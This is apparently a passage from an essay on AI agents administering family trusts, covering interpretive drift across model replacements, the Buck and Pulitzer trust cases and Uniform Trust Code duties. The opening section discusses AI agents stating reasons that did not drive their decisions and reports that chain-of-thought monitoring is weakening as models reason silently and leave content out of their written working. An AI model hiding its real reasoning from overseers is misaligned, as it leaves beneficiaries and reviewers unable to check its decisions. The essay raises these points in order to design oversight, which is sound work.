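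An executor who read only these summaries would find nothing wrong, and a later agent would treat the false approval as a fact of the precedent. The facts in an entry should therefore come from the original documents, such as the signed consent, not from the agent's summary.

The agent may also give a reason that is true but did not produce the decision, such as the size of the fund when it was in fact copying entry 9. The executor could look for signs of this in the working that the model writes before it answers, but this check is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests,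 GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

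A decision about a deposit may need little reasoning, so the estate's AI agent could reach it without writing down the steps that mattered, even if it didn't mean to conceal them.

The operator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the agent refuses a deposit because the fund is too small. The operator doubles the fund in the request and runs the request another hundred times, with everything else the same. If approvals rise from 20% to 75%, the size of the fund affected the decision. If they stay near 20%, the stated reason explains little, and the operator should record that result beside it in the log entry. The operator has to run this test while the model is still available.

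## Review by heirs and courts: the Buck and Pulitzer trusts

Someone must have the power to overrule an entry in a precedent log, and for a trust the final authority is a court. Judges have often had to apply a dead person's instructions in circumstances that person did not foresee. Murphy uses two such American cases to argue for an AI trustee. The judge held the trustees to the words of the will in one case and released them from those words in the other.

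### A county's fortune

Beryl Buck died in 1975 in Marin County, north of San Francisco. She left most of her estate in trust for "care for the needy in Marin County" and other charitable purposes there (Dale, 1987, *The Buck Trust*). The main asset was a block of oil shares that the tax authority valued at about $11.7 million and Shell bought for $253 million in 1979. The San Francisco Foundation, which chose the projects to fund, served five counties. Its own history, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, describes giving far more each year to Marin, the wealthiest, than to the other four combined.

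In January 1984 the Foundation asked a California court to let it spend some of the income in those other counties. It relied on *cy pres*, a doctrine that allows a court to redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. The Foundation argued that spending so much in a rich county was inefficient and that Buck had not expected the fund to be so large, though it didn't claim that Marin had run out of needs. John Simon, a Yale professor, supported the Foundation, pointing out that most foundations match the breadth of their giving to their size and asking whether Buck would have wanted to be the one exception.

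The evidence for keeping the money in Marin was strong. Buck had signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, and every one limited the money to Marin. John Elliott Cook, the lawyer who drafted them and her next-door neighbor since 1938, maintained that she would have wanted the limit whatever the size of the gift. He recalled that she thought the shares were worth much more than their market price. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties, and in August 1986 he found that Buck had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". *Charitable Gift Economy* (2015) quotes his ruling that neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy amounts to impracticability.

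Dale points out that the clause limited where the trustees could spend the money, but not who could benefit. Thompson relied on this in 1987 when he directed funds to three large projects, including a centre on ageing. Research done in Marin can help people anywhere, so the gift reached beyond the county without any change to its wording.

Many parties were able to object. California's attorney general, the county, Cook and a bank as co-trustees, and a council of Marin agencies opposed the Foundation. Forty-six objectors took its side and continued after the Foundation gave up in July 1986. Dale counts roughly three dozen lawyers, whose fees of more than $12 million came out of the trust.

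### A newspaper nobody could sell

When Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911, his shares in the company that published the New York *World* went into a trust, with his three sons as trustees. In a codicil to his will, he denied them any power to sell the shares "under any circumstances whatever". He also told them to preserve the paper in the spirit in which he had run it, "from motives higher than mere gain".

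In 1931 the sons asked a New York court for permission to sell the newspapers. In *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, Judge Foley relied heavily on the accounts, which showed that the company's three papers had lost an average of about $812,000 a year since 1926 and nearly $2 million in 1930 alone, and that the reserves would last about three months. The sons' lawyers argued narrowly that the codicil prohibited a sale of the shares but not of the newspapers. Foley found some support for this argument but preferred a broader ground, holding that in an emergency the law gives trustees an implied power of sale even where the will forbids one.

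Foley also had to decide what Pulitzer had wanted, and concluded that his "dominant purpose" must have been to provide a fair income for his children and pass on the capital intact. He reasoned that a man of Pulitzer's business ability could not have meant the papers to continue out of vanity until they had used up the trust. Foley inferred this largely from the trust's structure and his own idea of a sensible businessman, although what Pulitzer himself said about motives higher than gain suggests otherwise.

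The sons who asked for this reading stood to gain from it, because they received most of the trust's income. Of the fifteen people then in line for the capital, fourteen were children, and two guardians represented them in case their interests conflicted. Pulitzer had also reserved a tenth of the income for the principal editors and managers. Two former employees of the company tried to take part, but in a supplemental decision, also called *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, Foley held that they had no legal interest in the trust. Neither opinion mentions anyone with standing who argued for keeping the *World*. The sale may well still have been right, since the paper was in fact losing money.

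The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Buck's trustees could have kept doing what she asked indefinitely, whereas Pulitzer's would soon have had nothing left to manage. But Foley's finding of intent depended more on his own judgment than Thompson's did. Thompson had five consistent documents and a witness who had known Buck for decades, so another judge with the same evidence would probably have reached the same finding. An AI agent that has to decide whether a flat gets someone "established in life" is closer to Foley's position, unless the grandmother left worked answers.

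Murphy imagines being able to call Buck or Pulitzer and ask them. A model trained on Pulitzer's papers would have produced an answer for Foley, but it would have been a prediction based on the letters of a man who expected his newspapers to flourish.

In both cases the trustees knew they wanted to depart from the will, so they went to court first. An estate's AI agent whose reading of the will has drifted gives nobody that warning. Whether it pays for the flat or refuses, it explains the decision as an ordinary application of the clause.

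### What the Uniform Trust Code allows

The Uniform Trust Code is a model statute for American trusts, in force in thirty-six states according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Maine's version is typical. Its section *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances or inability to administer trust* says that a court may change a trust's terms if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change would further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable.

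Suppose the grandmother's deed limits any single payment to £30,000, and house prices then double. The trustee could ask a court to raise the limit to £60,000. If a new model instead treats the figure as adjusted for inflation, the grandchild may get the same amount, but without a hearing in which a cousin could have argued that the limit was meant to protect the fund.

Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* sets a separate rule for charitable gifts. Say the grandmother also endowed a typing prize at a local school, which no longer teaches typing. The trustee could apply to have the money redirected under *cy pres*, perhaps to a coding prize. A new model might treat coding as a kind of typing and award the prize anyway. Her heirs might prefer that the money return to her estate. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that under the traditional rule, whoever asks for *cy pres* must prove that the donor had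 a general charitable intent; otherwise, the money usually goes back to the estate. This gives the heirs a reason to argue that she cared only about typing. Maine's rule normally prevents that return.

Charities serve the public, so the state attorney general enforces their trusts. Whether a court hears a complaint can depend on who brings it. *Charitable Gift Economy* describes how a Philadelphia newspaper's editorial writer sued in 1953 to open the Barnes art collection to the public, as its founder's terms seemed to require. The court dismissed the case for lack of standing. Seven years later the attorney general asked for the same thing and won.

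No attorney general will oversee the grandchild clause, because it benefits a family. Its main protection is the beneficiaries' right to information. The Maine Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* requires a trustee to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed about the trust's administration, including the material facts they need to protect their interests, and to answer reasonable requests promptly.

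### Notice of a new model

When one trustee replaces another, the Utah Legislature requires the new trustee to send the beneficiaries its name, address and telephone number within 60 days of accepting the job. According to FindLaw's *Duty to inform and report*, the departing trustee must normally send them a report, unless a co-trustee remains. Vermont's version of the same section, on FindLaw, also requires trustees to give advance notice of any change in their fees.

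A model replacement triggers none of these duties, because the same company remains trustee and nobody has accepted or left a trusteeship. The grandchild might therefore get a letter about a small fee increase but hear nothing about a new model that approves flats 25 points less often. The grandchild could argue that this drop is a "material fact" under the general duty to inform. That seems right, but a trustee that never tested the new model doesn't know about the drop, so it can't disclose it.

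The 60-day rule for new trustees is only partly suited to new models. A new model takes on no liability, whereas a new trustee is a legal person who can turn the job down and whom the grandchild can sue. Human trustees also change rarely, but a family that received a formal notice at every model replacement would soon stop reading the notices. Notice 60 days after a replacement would also be too late for anyone whose request the new model had already refused.

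An operator can run the practice requests on a new model before it decides anything real, which nobody could do with a prospective human trustee. The deed could require the trustee to send the family the results before the replacement, showing which answers changed and by how much, since the version number alone would be useless to them.

### What the heirs will contest

Even a well-informed family won't object to every misreading. Suppose the deed divides whatever is left among five grandchildren when the youngest turns 30. Leaving investment returns aside, a £20,000 payment to the eldest reduces each final share by £4,000, so the eldest gains £16,000 overall. The other four have little reason to fall out with a sibling or cousin over £4,000 each, let alone hire a lawyer, particularly if they hope to ask for a deposit themselves. If the agent refuses the payment, the eldest alone loses £16,000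 and has a strong reason to complain.

Complaints can therefore mislead a reviewer. Suppose that over some years the agent makes ten wrongful refusals and ten wrongful payments, and the family contests six of the refusals and one of the payments. An executor who goes by the complaints will see an agent that errs towards strictness six times out of seven, and will probably tell the operator to make it more lenient, although its mistakes were evenly balanced. If the estate keeps a precedent log, the problem grows, because each successful complaint about a refusal adds an approval, and the nine unchallenged wrongful payments are already there for later models to follow.

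The youngest beneficiary loses most from generous drift. If the agent pays each of the four eldest £90,000 before the youngest is old enough to ask for anything, £40,000 of the original £400,000 is left. A six-year-old can't object, and the child's parents may have an older child who is receiving the payments.

In Pulitzer's case, the court dealt with this by having guardians represent the children. That is the best model for the grandchild clause, but the guardians took part because the sons had started a case. If nobody sues, there is no proceeding for a guardian to join. Some later beneficiaries may not be entitled to notice either. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) reports that when Oklahoma adopted its version of the Code, it narrowed the definition of a "qualified beneficiary", leaving out some people the model text would include who might inherit later.

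Strict drift may not reach a court either. With £16,000 at stake and an even chance of winning, a grandchild should not spend more than £8,000 on the case, and someone who can't afford a deposit may not have that much. The grandchild is more likely to complain to the executor, who can at least have the operator run the request again.

### Directors, protectors and a trust without an enforcer

The grandmother could also name her own reviewer, a trust director or protector with the power to approve payments or replace the trustee. O'Brien's *Law Firms as Trust Directors* explains how the Uniform Directed Trust Act, enacted in twenty jurisdictions, divides responsibility between director and trustee. A director owes the same duties as a trustee in a similar position, although the deed can reduce them. A trustee who follows the director's instructions is liable only for wilful misconduct. It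 has no duty to monitor the director or to tell anyone that it would have decided differently.

Trustees like this arrangement and charge less for it. In a Delaware case that O'Brien cites, a large firm quoted $62,500 a year to act as an ordinary trustee, but only $10,000 to act on a director's instructions. The saving is attractive for a small estate, but the family gives up a second opinion. If the director gets every instruction from an AI agent, and the trustee has no duty to question the director, the agent's misreading can be carried out without either the director or the trustee checking it.

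In FFI Practitioner, the lawyer Matthew Erskine describes a hypothetical trust whose director owes no fiduciary duty and lets an AI system reallocate investments without human review. The deed protects the trustee from liability for following the director. The trust is also "silent", so the trustee need not tell the beneficiaries it exists. If the AI system causes a loss, nobody is responsible and the beneficiaries don't know they have lost money. Erskine calls this a fiduciary vacuum and adds that people tend to defer to automated systems, especially when they face no consequences for failing to check.

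The scenario combines the most permissive features of trust law, and most families' trusts won't have all of them. Under the Code's standard text, as in the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111*, a deed can't remove the trustee's duty to act in good faith. But Erskine reports that Tennessee has removed good faith from its list of mandatory duties, and that several states let trustees move a trust to a more permissive jurisdiction. The grandmother's trust could hardly be entirely silent, since the grandchildren have to know about it to ask for money, but it could keep them from learning about the model, the log and each other's payments, which is enough to hide drift.

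Crawford (2026), in *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, likewise sees silent trusts and administration through proxies as limiting both what beneficiaries know and what courts can oversee. Crawford's other 2026 article says that somebody must be able to enforce a trust. The grandmother's trust looks sound by that test, because five people have a legal claim. But their claims protect the trust only if they know what the trustee is doing and want to stop it. Both may be true when the trustee wrongly refuses to pay, but beneficiaries usually don't want to stop a wrongful payment. The trust is therefore nearly as unprotected against wrongful payments as one with no beneficiaries.

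Crawford proposes stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and funding caps for trusts that serve purposes instead of people. Of these, a time limit would help the grandmother most, because a trust that must end when the youngest grandchild turns 30 will go through fewer model replacements than one that runs for centuries.

### Reviewing decisions that nobody disputes

An independent enforcer could bring the cases that heirs don't. The grandmother might appoint a protector who is not a beneficiary and is paid a fixed fee, with the power to challenge both payments and refusals. She could also require the protector's consent before the trustee adopts a new model. But an independent enforcer may still change its position. California's attorney general at first hinted that Marin might one day have more charity than it could use, but by the trial opposed the Foundation's petition. The office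 said its position had been consistent, but Dale reports that most observers thought it had reversed itself.

Regular accounts are of limited help because they record transactions but not refused requests. If a trustee's agent became much stricter, the family would see a growing fund and few withdrawals, which would look reassuring. The trustee's reports should therefore also list refusals and the amounts requested. Utah's version of the Code also lets beneficiaries waive their reports, and the older grandchildren might be happy to do so while the payments continue.

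Random sampling addresses the selection problem because it picks decisions whether or not anyone has complained. If one payment in ten goes beyond what the clause allows, a protector who examines 20 payments chosen at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The protector should draw a separate sample of refusals, and judge each request from the original papers before seeing what the agent decided. A single family may make fewer than 20 requests in a decade, in which case the protector can review them all. A trust company with thousands of estates could pool its samples and notice a change across many families sooner than any one family could.

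The auditor might use AI to get through the papers, but the model should come from a different provider, because one that shares the agent's weights will probably share its interpretation.

### What a court would need, and what it could do

A judge asked to review the refusal of a flat would need the deed, the grandmother's dated answers to practice requests, the record of which model decided, and the log entry with its supporting documents. The judge would also want a human witness. Cook could explain what Buck had told him, and lawyers could question him about it. If an agent made the decision, the executor or the operator's engineer would have to explain what tests they ran before the replacement and who approved the replacement.

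These records have to be made at the time of the decision. O'Brien describes a 2006 New York case in which a settlor had told the trustees to keep a large holding of one company's shares unless they had a compelling reason to sell. The share price collapsed and the beneficiaries sued. The court rejected their claim because a compelling reason to sell could not be established in hindsight. An executor who starts testing a model only after the grandchild has sued will have trouble showing what anyone knew beforehand.

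If someone has preserved the old model, the court can use evidence that the Buck and Pulitzer courts did not have. Experts for both sides could put the grandchild's request to the old and new agents and compare how often each approves it. Each expert would be tempted to choose the wording that favoured their client, which is the "prompt shopping" that Purushothama and colleagues warned about. The judge should therefore settle the wordings before anyone runs the test.

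But the court may decline to correct the drift even when the evidence for it is clear. In his supplemental decision, Foley held that the court could not review the trustees' choice among the editors and managers unless there was fraud or a diversion of the money. Courts are similarly reluctant to replace a trustee's honest discretion with their own. Either answer about the flat is defensible, so a judge might uphold both the old agent's approval and the new agent's refusal. The court could not then correct the fall from 70% to 45%, because each decision is acceptable on its own. The grandchild would do better to argue that the trustee never exercised its discretion, because it adopted an untested model and followed its answers.

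A court is more useful for settling what the clause means. The Hawaii Legislature's *Act 32* (2021) notes that the Code gives parties ready access to a judge when they want supervision, as well as when they are in dispute. The trustee could ask once whether "established in life" can include a first home. If the judge says yes, the operator can give that ruling to every later model along with the deed, so the models have one less thing to interpret. Similarly, Foley ruled in Pulitzer's case that the trustees had the power to sell, but he refused to approve the particular contract and left the price and the buyer to the company's directors.

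Cost is the obstacle. The fees in the Buck case came to less than 3% of a fund worth about $450 million. The same share of the grandmother's £400,000 is under £12,000, which might cover a simple application but probably not a trial. Arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker whose ruling is usually final, may be cheaper. In *The Use of AI-Based Technologies in Arbitrating Trust Disputes* (2023), Tritt thought that AI could help a human arbitrator but was poorly suited to replace one in trust disputes, which tend to be complex, emotional and unlike one another. Tritt's view that the technology was not advanced enough now looks outdated. The stronger objection now is that an AI arbitrator would also need replacing every year or two, and could drift as the agent does.

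### When the court's reading changes

Courts also change their readings. In 1931 Foley played down Pulitzer's wish to keep the *World* going and treated the family's income as his main purpose. Three years later the family asked whether Pulitzer's children could choose who would inherit the shares. *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (Foley, 1934) described an elaborate plan for the family to control the paper for as long as the law allowed. Foley held that the power to choose the heirs was part of that plan, so it ended when the newspapers were sold. The two decisions are consistent, but they emphasise different purposes in the same document, and the first affected clauses that nobody had argued about in 1931. An agent's new reading of "established in life" could likewise affect other parts of the grandmother's deed, such as a gift to any grandchild who is not yet established.

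*Charitable Gift Economy* explains that dissatisfaction with the Buck decision led reformers to press for a wider rule, and the Uniform Trust Code of 2000 allowed *cy pres* where a purpose has become "wasteful". It's not clear that Buck's trustees would have won under the new rule. Under an official comment on the equivalent rule in the *Restatement of Trusts*, a merely better use of the money is not enough, and in 1983 the Foundation's director wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the income available. Still, a court today would have to consider whether the trust's purpose had become wasteful, which Thompson did not do.

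A more recent decision published by the New York State Courts still cites Foley's 1931 ruling in the Pulitzer case as authority for letting trustees sell assets that a settlor wanted them to keep.

Agents could eventually influence the courts in turn. Suppose that for twenty years thousands of estates run on a few providers' models, and those models treat a first home as part of getting established in life. A judge in 2060 who asks how trustees usually interpret the phrase will find a large body of consistent practice, and might follow it without knowing that it began with a model update.
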